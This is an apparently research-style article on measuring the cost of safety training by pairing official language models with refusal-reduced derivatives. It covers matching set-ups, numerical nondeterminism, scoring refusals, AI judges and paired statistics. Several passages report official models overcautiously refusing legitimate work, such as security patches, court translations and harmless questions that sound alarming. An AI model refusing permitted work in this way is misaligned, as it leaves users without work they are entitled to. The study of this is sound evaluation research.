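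Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate about one company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence from 0 to 1, chose a time horizon of one, two or four weeks, and wrote a one-sentence criticism of its own decision. Running each case five times for 60 companies over 18 weeks gave 5,400 decisions per arm and 21,600 in total, with no refusals from the official models.

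The table gives the derivative's result minus the official model's, with 95% confidence intervals. Each week counts as one observation in those intervals, because all decisions in a week share the same market news.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
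| Choice of a one-week horizon | −0.24 points (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 points (−46.5 to −37.5) |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 words (7.1 to 7.7) |

The Gemma and Qwen derivatives were both more optimistic than the official models, but stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma's and rose much more in Qwen's. An evaluator therefore can't measure the side effects of an alteration in one model family and subtract them from results in another.

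Both arms of a pair received identical evidence, and the gap in optimism also appeared in weeks when the Polish market fell (9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen), so the 15.4% rise in the country's main index over the period is unlikely to explain the gap. A general failure to follow instructions is also unlikely, because the derivatives always produced output in the required format. However, Gemma's derivative was vaguer about what would change its conclusion, naming a specific price or level in 85% of its answers, compared with 95% for the official model.

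These results measure the models' dispositions rather than their skill. Fafuła chose a nearly unpredictable task for this purpose, and no arm beat buying the shares and holding them. Predicting more price rises is neither better nor worse performance, so the study does not estimate a safety tax.

Fafuła attributes the differences to the removal of refusals. But huihui-ai has not fully published its method, so the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the derivatives as published behave differently. The study also covers only one task, in Polish, and derivatives from a single source.

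### Two contaminated runs

Before the main study, Fafuła ran a pilot on a quantised pair. Both arms used the 4-bit NVFP4 format, but one was quantised with ModelOpt and the other with llm-compressor. The pilot also involved a transplanted model component and a hand-edited chat template. Its main finding was that removing refusals also reduced expressed doubt, as the derivative gave fewer low-confidence answers and criticised its own decisions in less doubtful language.

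The finding about confidence did not replicate in the full-precision study, where the share of answers with a stated confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% in the official Gemma to 30% in its derivative. Only the change in language replicated, with both derivatives using fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertainty". The pilot's decisions were also less stable. Its five runs of the same case disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5–9% in the four full-precision arms.

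Fafuła concludes that studies without matched quantisers may measure the quantiser instead of the alteration. The pilot shows that this is a risk, but not how much of the false result came from the quantisers, because the prompt, the template and the transplanted component also differed.

The other contamination occurred in the main study. Gemma's derivative came with an older chat template that mishandled one way of structuring messages, so the model received its system prompt wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, with visible codes in place of line breaks. The run still produced 5,400 valid decisions. Fafuła caught the problem by reconstructing the text each model had received and checking it against the token counts in the server's logs. He discarded the whole run and repeated it with the official template.

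Qwen's derivative also had a different template, but both templates produced identical text for the messages in this study, and the token counts matched in all 1,080 combinations of company and week. Comparing template files would have flagged both Qwen and Gemma, while comparing the rendered text showed a difference only for Gemma. Token counts alone are a weaker check because different prompts can have the same length.

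### Departures from the preregistered plan

Fafuła had preregistered the study, writing down the predictions and analysis before collecting the data. Of the three main predictions, only the one about optimism is a confirmed preregistered result.

The second prediction was that official models would give more answers with a confidence of 0.45 or less. At most 0.2% of answers in any arm had confidence that low, so the test was uninformative. Fafuła chose the 0.60 threshold after seeing the data, and at that threshold Gemma's result was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

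The third prediction was that derivatives would use fewer words expressing doubt. The plan required a fixed word list before the run, but Fafuła drew one up only afterwards and therefore labels the result exploratory. The result depends heavily on the list, since adding concessions such as "although" and "but" makes the combined score rise in Gemma's derivative and fall in Qwen's.

Three smaller departures from the plan are less worrying. The plan made the second phase, on 40 medium-sized companies, conditional on a result from the first phase, on 20 large ones. Fafuła judged that the condition was met while the faulty Gemma run was still in the data, but the clean run met it more clearly, with a 14.3-point shift. He also analysed individual decisions grouped by week, a more cautious choice than first combining the five runs of each case as planned. Finally, the plan gave the wrong start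 date, which fell on a Sunday although the study used Saturdays.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

The same weights and prompt often give different answers from run to run, even at a temperature of zero, where there is no random draw. This happens because computers round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

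*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) illustrates this with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1.

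A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into pieces and computes them in parallel. The order of addition depends on the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. The resulting tiny rounding errors can change which token is most likely when two are almost tied. In one of Yuan's examples, "know" was more likely than "have" in one set-up (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was more likely in another (46.65% to 46.64%), so the two answers diverged from that word on.

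The team ran four models at temperature zero under 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups was:

| Number format | AIME'24 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points |
| FP16 (16-bit, with finer rounding) | 5.74 points | 1.12 points |
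| FP32 (32-bit) | 0 points | 0.12 points |

On AIME'24, a 9.15-point gap is nearly three problems, about as much as s1.1-32B lost on the same competition after SafeChain training. An evaluator who ran each arm once on different hardware could get a gap of that size with no intervention. On MATH500, more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point under BF16, compared with 2.2% under FP32, but most of these divergences cancelled out in the average. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant that gives much shorter answers, varied by only 1.71 points on AIME'24 under BF16.

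Computing in FP32 fixes most of the problem but roughly doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues also propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

Sampling at a normal temperature doesn't remove the rounding errors, but the evaluator can average over more runs. Under BF16, the same DeepSeek model's average score on AIME'24 had a standard deviation across set-ups of 1.72 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.37 points with 64. Yuan and colleagues attribute this variation largely to limited precision, but the FP32 figures were similar, at 1.18 and 0.74 points, so much of it may come from random sampling.

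Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the underlying probabilities over 50 repetitions of each prompt. They varied noticeably only for tokens with a probability between about 0.1 and 0.9. The reason lies in how a model turns its internal scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and one has probability *p*, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes *p* by about

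p(1 − p) × δ

This is 0.25δ when the two tokens are equally likely but about 0.01δ when one has a probability of 99%. A model that often gives competing tokens similar probabilities, or that writes long answers, will therefore vary more. Safety training can change both properties, so the two arms of a pair may not be equally stable.

Fu's team found more variation with larger batches, but Yuan's team found more with smaller ones, so neither is reliably the safer choice. Evaluators can at least use the same batch size for both arms.

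Repeating a run at temperature zero on the same machine does not solve this either. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted llama.cpp and got exactly the same result on all 2,400 questions for both models. If rounding happens to favour one arm in such a set-up, every repetition will favour it in the same way. On vLLM, between 0 and 22 answers changed after a restart, depending on the model and its number format. These models only choose from a list, so long written answers would probably diverge more often.

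### How answers change while accuracy stays level

Quantisation changes far more answers than a restart does. At 4 bits, between 3.5% and 5.8% of the answers in Blagojevich and Sunderland's test differed from those of the full-precision model on the same engine. Average accuracy can hide nearly all of these changes. Over the full set of 31,275 questions, quantising the larger model to Q4_K_M changed 1,000 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another, a net loss of six correct answers.

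*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), an early study of such flips, explains why gains and losses tend to balance, even though most answers start out right and there are more ways to be wrong. Models usually give correct answers by a wider margin than wrong ones, so rounding changes them less often. When a wrong answer to a four-option question does change, it has roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming correct. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and quantisation changes 3% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The model loses 21 correct answers and gains about 20, so 81 answers change while accuracy falls by about 0.1 percentage points.

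Quantisation also changes written answers. Helcig and colleagues quantised Qwen3-8B to an average of 5.7 bits per weight, which preserved 99.3% of its benchmark performance. Given the same text, the original and quantised models differed in their most likely next token at 1.9% of positions, mostly in style, such as a synonym or a comma. If such disagreements were independent, only about 15% of 100-token answers would be identical.

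Kübler and colleagues object to using flips, or changed answers, as evidence that a model has become worse. Flips also occur after changes that should not affect quality, such as a different batch size, and a flip count does not show whether the gains outweigh the losses. This objection is sound for measuring a safety tax, because the quantity of interest is the average signed difference, not the number of flips.

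Flips still matter because they add noise. If each answer is simply right or wrong and the two arms are equally accurate, the standard error of the mean paired difference is

√(flip rate / number of tasks)

where the flip rate counts only answers that change between right and wrong. Kübler and colleagues give 10% as a typical rate for optimised models. With 200 tasks, the standard error is then 2.2 points, and a 95% interval extends about 4.4 points to either side. Quantising one arm can therefore hide a real tax of a few points even if it leaves that arm's accuracy unchanged. It also makes individual cases misleading. An evaluator who reads through the tasks that only one arm solved, looking for what safety training damaged, will find many that changed because of rounding.

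### A matching checklist

An evaluator can make most of these checks in an afternoon, before the main run begins.

- Compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for every weight, configuration, tokeniser and template file. The weight hashes record exactly which release each arm used. If any of the other files differ between the arms, find out why.
- Save the full text that each arm receives after the template has done its work, for several tasks of every type, and compare it character by character. Then check that the server's token counts match for every task in the main run.
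- Use the same engine version and launch options for both arms. Record the precision of the weights, the intermediate results and the engine's working memory, as well as any optional packages that could change how it does the arithmetic.
- Set the context and output limits explicitly, and count how often each arm reaches them. Set the temperature and other sampling values explicitly too, so that neither arm uses defaults from its own folder.
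- Fix the reasoning setting, including any limit on the number of reasoning tokens. Read a few raw answers from each arm to confirm that reasoning is on or off as intended and that the parser handles both arms correctly.
- Use the same type and number of processors, with the same batch size. If the work needs several machines, give each machine an equal share of both arms.
- Interleave the runs by giving each task to both arms close together in time, in random order. If the two models don't fit in memory together, alternate between them in short blocks. A software update or a slow server will then affect both arms, not only the one that ran last.

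## Choosing tasks and scoring refusals apart from failures

Most benchmarks report a single success rate, the share of tasks solved. A safety intervention can lower that rate by making the model refuse tasks, perform worse on the tasks it attempts, or produce output that the scoring software or the tools can't use. These losses need different remedies. A model that recognises legitimate requests more reliably will refuse fewer of them, but it won't regain a skill it has lost.

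### Labelling each run

The simplest safeguard is to record why each run failed. David and Gervais (2026) do this in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* for agents, which are models that work through a task by issuing commands to software tools. They give each failed run a single main label, which separates refusals from tool problems and from failures at the task.

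Format failures can obscure all other results. In David and Gervais' pilot runs, the program that passes commands to the tools accepted only one exact format, and this caused most of the failures in several of the official models' test conditions. The full experiments used a version that lists the available files at the start and repairs two common formatting mistakes, but kept the same test for success. Such repairs favor whichever arm makes more of those mistakes, so an evaluator should apply them to both arms and count how often each arm needed them.

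An evaluation needs a written definition of refusal. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as a refusal only when the model explicitly declines because of the content or on ethical grounds. A model that can't proceed because the input is malformed has not refused. This distinction matters because models can decline for reasons unrelated to safety training. When the researchers behind *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, removed the pictures from some questions, models in the GPT-5 family occasionally declined to answer and sensibly explained that the figure was missing.

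Evaluators should also label refusals before rating quality. *Beyond Recall* (2026) examined 192 answers in which a model said it lacked the necessary information. AI judges should have given all of them the lowest score, 1, but 9.4% averaged 2 or more, including 3.1% that averaged 3 or more. This happened especially when the answer repeated relevant facts. Judges might also score a polite safety refusal too high.

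### Total effect and effect among attempts

Once each run has a label, the evaluator can estimate two quantities. The total effect is the mean paired difference over all tasks, with every refusal scored as zero. It measures how much completed work a user loses. The effect among attempts is the mean paired difference over the tasks that both arms attempted, and it is meant to detect a loss in quality. Format failures count here as failed attempts.

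*JMed48k* uses the scoring needed to measure the total effect. It counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as wrong, so every model is scored on the same number of questions and can't raise its accuracy by skipping the hard ones.

An arm's total score is the share of tasks it attempts multiplied by its average score on those attempts. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula, coverage times quality, but treats malformed answers like refusals and leaves both out of the quality score.

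An invented example shows how far the results can diverge. Of 100 tasks, the aligned arm refuses 20 hard ones and solves 48 of the other 80. The modified arm, which lacks the safety intervention, attempts all 100 and solves the same 48 plus two of the 20 that the aligned arm refused.

| Tasks counted | Modified arm | Aligned arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, with refusals scored as zero | 50% | 48% | +2 points |
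| Only those each arm answered | 50% (50 of 100) | 60% (48 of 80) | −10 points |
| The 80 that both arms attempted | 60% (48 of 80) | 60% (48 of 80) | 0 points |

Scoring only the answered tasks makes the safety intervention appear to improve the model by 10 points, even though the aligned arm solved no task that the modified arm failed. Its average rose because it refused the hardest fifth of the test. An evaluator who drops refusals from each arm separately no longer compares the arms on the same tasks, and so loses the benefit of pairing.

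Restricting both arms to the 80 shared tasks fixes this, but the tie at 60% describes only those 80. The aligned arm refused the harder tasks, so the easier ones were left. If safety training damaged the model's ability on hard tasks, this comparison couldn't detect it. A different intervention would leave a different set of tasks, so effects measured on attempted tasks may not be comparable across pairs of models.

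Worst-case bounds show how much the refusals could affect the comparison. If the aligned arm had attempted the 20 hard tasks, it could have solved anywhere from none to all of them, so its score would lie between 48% and 68%, and the paired difference between +2 and −18 points. A difference of −18 points is implausible because the modified arm solved only two of the 20, but the aligned arm's answers can't rule it out. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, reports bounds of this kind because judges sometimes decline to give a verdict.

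Leading models now refuse often enough for the scoring of refusals to affect real rankings. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco et al., 2026) tested models on 203 life-science tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average on tasks that required checking an analysis, 83.8 out of 100, but this covered only 56.9% of those tasks. It also had the highest average for forming hypotheses, 76.1, but this covered only 9.1% of the tasks, or two out of 22. *DISCERN* reports coverage beside each score and leaves Fable 5 out of the ranking. It also calculates what a customer would get if Claude Opus 5 answered whatever Fable 5 refused. That combination scored 79.1 on checking analyses and 65.9 on forming hypotheses, compared with 81.7 and 63.0 for Opus 5 alone.

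Discarding refusals can hide other harms. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that a bias test that filters out refusals before scoring can't detect when a model refuses questions about some groups more often than questions about others. Its evidence comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Refusals also vary from run to run. Wuhrmann's team gave each prompt to five models three times. At least one run produced a refusal or a disclaimer (a warning about the content) in 18.9% of the combinations of prompt and model, but all three runs did in 6.0%. With one run per task, the set of tasks that both arms attempted therefore depends partly on chance. An evaluator with several runs can include every task that both arms attempted at least once, and average each arm's score over its attempts.

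### Choosing tasks and controls

The tasks should be legitimate, so that refusing them is a real loss, and close enough to dangerous subjects to trigger the model's safety behaviour. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) argue in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that ordinary benchmarks rarely trigger this behaviour. Their paper uses three sets of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

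At least one arm must also be able to solve some of the tasks. Otherwise both will score zero, and the difference will be zero whatever the intervention did.

Choosing tasks because one arm refused them is risky. Suppose an evaluator keeps only the tasks that the official model refused in a trial run. Refusals are partly random, so the official model would refuse fewer of these tasks on a second attempt even if nothing had changed. Comparing its trial run with a new run of the modified model would therefore exaggerate the effect of the modification. Wuhrmann's team instead ranked 648 extracts from Swiss court rulings by the severity of the crimes described, as judged by three AI models, and kept the top 100. This choice still depended partly on the models' behaviour, because the team justified the cutoff by showing that refusals and disclaimers became rare further down the list.

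Control tasks are ordinary tasks unrelated to safety, run under the same conditions. They help to separate the effect of refusals and other safety behaviour from a general difference between the two models. The estimate is a difference between two gaps:

safety-specific effect = (mean paired difference on safety-related tasks) − (mean paired difference on control tasks)

Suppose a refusal-reduced derivative solves 50% of a set of security tasks and the official model solves 48%, a gap of +2 points. On ordinary programming tasks, the derivative solves 54% and the official model 60%, a gap of −6. The safety-specific effect is 2 − (−6) = +8 points. If the alteration lowered the derivative's score by 6 points on both kinds of task, the raw gap of +2 omits 6 of the 8 points that the official model loses on security work.

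The calculation depends on control tasks that resemble the safety-related ones in difficulty, length and answer format, since the same damage may lower scores by six points on one kind of task and two on another. Subtracting the gaps also removes any real loss common to both kinds of task. If safety training made a model five points worse at all programming, both gaps would be +5 and the safety-specific effect would be zero, so an evaluator should report the two gaps as well as their difference. Controls can also show that a gap isn't limited to safety-related tasks, as they did for David and Gervais, whose Gemma models showed a gap on ordinary coding tasks too.

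### Where code repairs fail

Li and colleagues tracked attempts to repair software vulnerabilities through five stages, which shows where a loss arises. They compared Google's gemma-4-31B-it with a refusal-reduced derivative. Both models ran in the 4-bit Q4_K_M format on the same llama.cpp server at a temperature of zero. The researchers asked each model to patch 59 known vulnerabilities in Java programs, using three wordings of the request for each vulnerability, for a total of 177 tasks per model.

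A patch is usable if the software can extract it from the answer. It must then apply to the original code, compile, block the known attack and pass the project's wider tests. The percentages below are shares of all 177 tasks.

| Stage reached | Derivative | Official model | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | 67.8% (120) | 29.9% (53) | +37.9 points |
| Applied | 65.0% (115) | 24.9% (44) | +40.1 points |
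| Compiled | 32.8% (58) | 9.0% (16) | +23.7 points |
| Attack blocked | 6.8% (12) | 1.7% (3) | +5.1 points |
| All tests passed | 3.4% (6) | 1.1% (2) | +2.3 points |

Most of the gap appears at the first stage. But that stage mixes refusals with malformed answers, so the 70% of tasks on which the official model gave no usable patch is not its refusal rate. The later stages don't cleanly measure quality either. About 48% of the derivative's usable patches compiled, compared with 30% of the official model's, but each figure covers only the tasks for which that model gave a usable patch, and the two sets of tasks differ. The final difference matters most to someone trying to fix a program, but it is only six successes against two.

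The wording of the request had a large effect. The neutral version asked for an ordinary code review. The authorised version added that this was an internal security review with permission to inspect the code, and a third version used professional security terms such as "exploitability". The official model produced 32 usable patches out of 59 with the neutral wording, 13 with the authorised wording and 8 with the security terms. Telling the model that it had permission led to fewer usable patches, perhaps because the sentence mentioned security.

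All three versions used the same vulnerabilities, so the neutral one can serve as a control for the two with security-related wording. The derivative gave a usable patch in 67.8% of cases with the neutral wording and averaged the same rate across the other two. The official model's rate fell from 54.2% with the neutral wording to an average of 17.8% with the other two. The gap between the models grew from 13.6 to 50.0 points, and the 36.4-point increase is an estimate of how much the security-related wording added to it.

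The neutral wording also reversed the final repair result, with the official model fully repairing two of the Java programs and the derivative one. In similar tests with neutral wording, the official model repaired 6 of 71 Python cases to the derivative's 5, and 7 of 65 C and C++ cases to the derivative's 4. It also gave more usable answers, 68 to 61 in Python and 62 to 54 in C and C++. The derivative was altered to refuse less, so its extra unusable answers are probably format failures, possibly caused by the alteration. The counts are too small to show that either model is better at repairs, but they show that the large Java gap depends heavily on how the request is phrased.

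Wording can also change answer quality when models refuse almost nothing. In another test, Li's team asked the models to name the type of weakness in code, and both Gemma models gave usable answers 97.3% of the time. With neutral wording, the official model was right 23.0% of the time and the derivative 18.0%. With the authorised wording, the official model dropped to 17.25% and the derivative rose slightly to 18.75%. Counting refusals would not have revealed this change. The change did not appear in a second pair, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, where the derivative led by 2 to 2.5 points with all three wordings.

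### Answers rated by an AI judge

A program can test a code patch, but it can't test whether advice is helpful or a translation is faithful, so evaluators often use another language model to judge these. The judge may favour an answer because of its position. Suppose it picks the first answer 60% of the time when the two are equally good. If the derivative's answer always comes first, the derivative will appear to win 60% of such comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts brings this back to 50%. Randomising the order also gives 50% on average, but with more noise.

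Yoon and colleagues used both orders in their main experiment, which compared four official models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B) with derivatives made by huihui-ai. Each model answered 300 alarming but harmless questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The judge, GPT-5-mini, compared the answers on a five-point scale, with a tie in the middle and one answer being significantly better at each end. It was instructed to prefer the answer that met more of the request and not to reward refusals, so the result is close to a total effect.

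The team defines the "Safety Cost" as the derivative's win rate, so 50%, rather than zero, means no difference. In English, the derivatives averaged 17.5% for Gemma, 28.4% for Qwen2.5 and 50.1% for Llama. The judge therefore clearly preferred the official Gemma and Qwen2.5 models and had no preference between the Llama versions. These figures do not show a net loss from safety training. The low win rates may partly reflect damage to the derivatives, as Gemma's averaged 62.2% on ordinary multilingual benchmarks, compared with 66.0% for the official model.

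The study's main claim is that safety training hurts users of the five languages other than English more than it hurts English users. Results for two models suggest this, since the win rate of Gemma's derivative was 19.3 points higher in those languages than in English, and that of Qwen2.5's was 10.9 points higher. But the gap was only 0.6 points for Llama, and for Qwen3 the win rate was 10.3 points higher in English.

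Refusals explain only part of these gaps. On one of the three question sets, the official Gemma model refused 1% of questions in English and 8% in Vietnamese, while the derivative refused none. The derivative's win rate rose from 7.5% in English to 25.7% in Vietnamese. Even if every extra refusal turned a loss for the derivative into a win, refusals would account for only 7 of the 18 percentage points. The rest must come from differences in the answers, most often in how practical and complete the judge found them.

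As a control, the team repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary instructions. The gap between English and the other languages shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5 (−0.1 points). These gaps were 13.1 and 11.0 points smaller than in the main experiment, which supports the view that most of the disparity is specific to questions near the safety boundary. However, unlike in the main experiment, the judge saw each control pair only once, in random order, and the prompt did not include an instruction to be concise.

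Judges may also prefer longer answers. When Yoon's team kept only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the gap fell to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. This check has the same weakness as scoring only answered tasks, because the intervention affects answer length. Refusals tend to be short, so matching on length probably removes many of them along with any bias towards long answers.

The team also trained a pair of sibling models from Qwen3-8B-Base. Both learned from the same 60,000 examples, with 20,000 safety examples added for one and 20,000 ordinary examples for the other. This design avoids both the damage found in derivatives and the unequal amounts of data in Bekbayev's study. The sibling without safety training won 57.9% of comparisons in English, which shows a real but modest disadvantage for the safety-trained one, but it won only 41.6% on average in four other languages.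 But the safety examples were all in English, while the ordinary ones covered six languages, so the siblings differed in more than safety content.

AI judges can also refuse. In *JudgeSense*, one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none. Recording these refusals as formatting errors misstates the problem, and the items that remain are not a random sample. An evaluator should count missing verdicts separately for each judge.

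In their criminal-court study, Wuhrmann and colleagues asked for ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models to draft translations and summaries, and the models sometimes refuse when the text describes violent or sexual crimes. The team built 5,200 prompts in French, German, Italian and English from 100 extracts. They then compared Llama-3.3-70B with a copy they had altered to refuse less. Refusals fell from 6.8% in the original to zero in the altered copy, and disclaimers fell from 7.9% to 5.1%.

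Three AI judges labelled refusals and disclaimers by majority vote and rated quality in a separate step. They agreed almost perfectly on refusals and fairly well on disclaimers. However, for these labels they read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they may have missed warnings at the end of long translations. They could not agree on whether a translation had softened explicit details, a form of partial refusal that simple labels don't capture.

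For translation quality, the three judges gave the official model average scores of 4.62, 4.14 and 4.47 on a five-point scale. All three scored the altered model slightly lower, by 0.07, 0.01 and 0.09, respectively. The judges differed in strictness by up to 0.48 points, far more than these declines, but that difference largely cancels when the same judge scores both models. The judges often ranked individual translations differently, and the team did not check the ratings against human experts.

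The total effect, which includes refusals, probably has the opposite sign from the effect among attempted translations. The official model refused 6.4% of translations, and the altered model refused none. If the quality ratings cover only translations that both versions attempted, and a refusal receives the lowest score of 1, the official model's average drops from 4.41 to about 4.19, while the altered model's stays at about 4.35. The total effect would then be about +0.16 points, compared with about −0.06 among attempted translations.

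## Estimating the difference with paired errors and the bootstrap

Once every run has a score, the mean paired difference is easy to compute. Estimating its uncertainty is harder, and depends on whether the analyst keeps the two arms' results on each task paired and on what the analyst treats as an independent observation.

The invented data below will serve for most of the calculations. Each arm attempted ten tasks, five times each.

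| Task | Successes without intervention | Successes with intervention | Paired difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | −0.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | +0.4 |
| Total | 36 of 50 (72%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | Mean +0.22 |

The intervention appears to cost 22 percentage points.

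### The paired standard error

Let a be a task's score without the intervention, b its score with it, and ā and b̄ the two averages. The difference a − b lies (a − ā) − (b − b̄) away from its own average. Squaring this gives

(a − ā)² + (b − b̄)² − 2(a − ā)(b − b̄)

Averaging the three terms over tasks gives the variance of the difference:

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive when the tasks that are easier than average for one arm also tend to be easier than average for the other. Dividing the whole expression by n, the number of tasks, gives the variance of the mean difference, and its square root is the standard error. An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance term, so pairing lowers the variance by 2 Cov(a, b)/n.

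Miller adds that random variation in individual runs contributes nothing to this covariance, because the two arms sample their answers independently. Pairing therefore reduces the variance only to the extent that the same tasks are easy or hard for both arms.

In the ten-task data, the variance of the success rates is 0.0996 without the intervention and 0.1356 with it, and the covariance is 0.0711. (These figures divide by n − 1, the usual correction when the mean comes from the same data.) The two standard errors are

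unpaired: √((0.0996 + 0.1356) / 10) = 0.153

paired: √((0.0996 + 0.1356 − 2 × 0.0711) / 10) = 0.096

or 15.3 and 9.6 points. Pairing removes about 60% of the variance. An evaluator who used separate sets of tasks for the two arms would need about 25 tasks per arm to get the same precision.

With only ten tasks, the standard error is itself a rough estimate, so multiplying it by 1.96 gives too narrow an interval. Student's t distribution allows for this. For ten differences the multiplier is 2.262, and the 95% interval is

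22 ± 2.262 × 9.64 = 0.2 to 43.8 points

The unpaired interval runs from about −10 to 54, so it includes zero. The paired interval barely excludes zero, and the data are compatible with a loss of one point or of 40.

### Clustered scores

The calculation above treats the ten tasks as independent. Often they are not. Several repair tasks may come from the same program, or several questions from the same passage of text, and an arm that misreads the passage may get all its questions wrong. Such a group is a cluster. For clustered data, Miller gives the standard error of the mean paired difference as

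SE = (1/n) √( Σ over clusters of [ Σ within the cluster of (dᵢ − d̄) ]² )

where dᵢ is a single paired difference, d̄ is their average and n is the number of differences. The formula adds up the deviations inside each cluster before squaring. If the deviations are unrelated, they partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all point the same way, they pile up, and at the extreme each cluster carries no more information than one question.

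Accounting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34, about three times as large, when clustering them by passage. Clustering almost doubled the standard error on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in several languages, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios are for one model's score and may be smaller for a paired difference, because subtraction removes any passage difficulty that affects both arms equally.

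Repeated runs of a task also form a cluster. Treating the 50 pairs of runs in the example as ten clusters of five gives a standard error of 9.1 points. This is the earlier calculation on task averages, except that it divides by 10 instead of 9. When every task has the same number of runs, the simplest correct method is to average each task's runs and analyze only the averages. If the tasks themselves come in groups, the group should be the cluster.

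### Noise from the tasks and noise from the answers

The 9.6-point standard error combines variation from which tasks are in the test with variation from how each run went. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise, and their variances add up to the total variance. More runs reduce only prediction noise, while more tasks reduce both, so an evaluator deciding how to spend a budget needs to know which is larger.

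The variance between runs of the same task measures prediction noise. In the ten-task data, adding the two arms' run-to-run variances and averaging over tasks gives 0.30 for a single run per arm, or 0.06 for an average of five runs per arm. The task-level differences have a variance of 0.093, which includes the 0.06 from prediction noise, so the remaining 0.033 comes from variation between tasks.

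About two thirds of the squared standard error therefore comes from run-to-run variation. Running each task a very large number of times would reduce the standard error from 9.6 points to about 5.7, though this forecast is rough with only ten tasks. Someone who cared only about these ten tasks could ignore data noise and use a standard error of 7.7 points, but evaluations rarely have such a narrow aim.

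The subtraction is easy to forget, but leaving it out biases the estimated data variance. Wang found a typical error of about 70% on MATH500 with five answers per question, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions doesn't reduce the bias, because it affects all of them.

Wang measured prediction noise and data noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, with 164 programming problems and models that solve about half, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Lowering the temperature may reduce prediction noise but increase data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated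 at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total hardly changed.

These figures all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang did not examine clustering. Averaging many answers can also overstate the harm from a safety intervention that makes a model's answers more varied, depending on how people use the model. Suppose the chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to 60% on every question. The average score drops by 30 points, but a user who asks many times and takes the most common answer would still be right almost every time.

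### The bootstrap

The bootstrap computes an interval by simulation instead of with the formula. It draws new samples from the sampled tasks, which stand in for all the tasks that could have been in the test.

1. Average the runs within each task, separately for each arm.
2. Draw ten tasks at random from the ten, putting each one back before the next draw. Whenever a task comes up, take both arms' averages for it.
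3. Compute the mean paired difference for the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the 10,000 results. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

One draw might produce tasks 5, 2, 8, 8, 1, 10, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Tasks 5 and 8 appear twice, tasks 4 and 6 do not appear, and the mean difference is 26 points. Over all possible draws, the middle 95% of mean differences run from 4 to 40 points. If the tasks come in clusters, step 2 should draw whole clusters.

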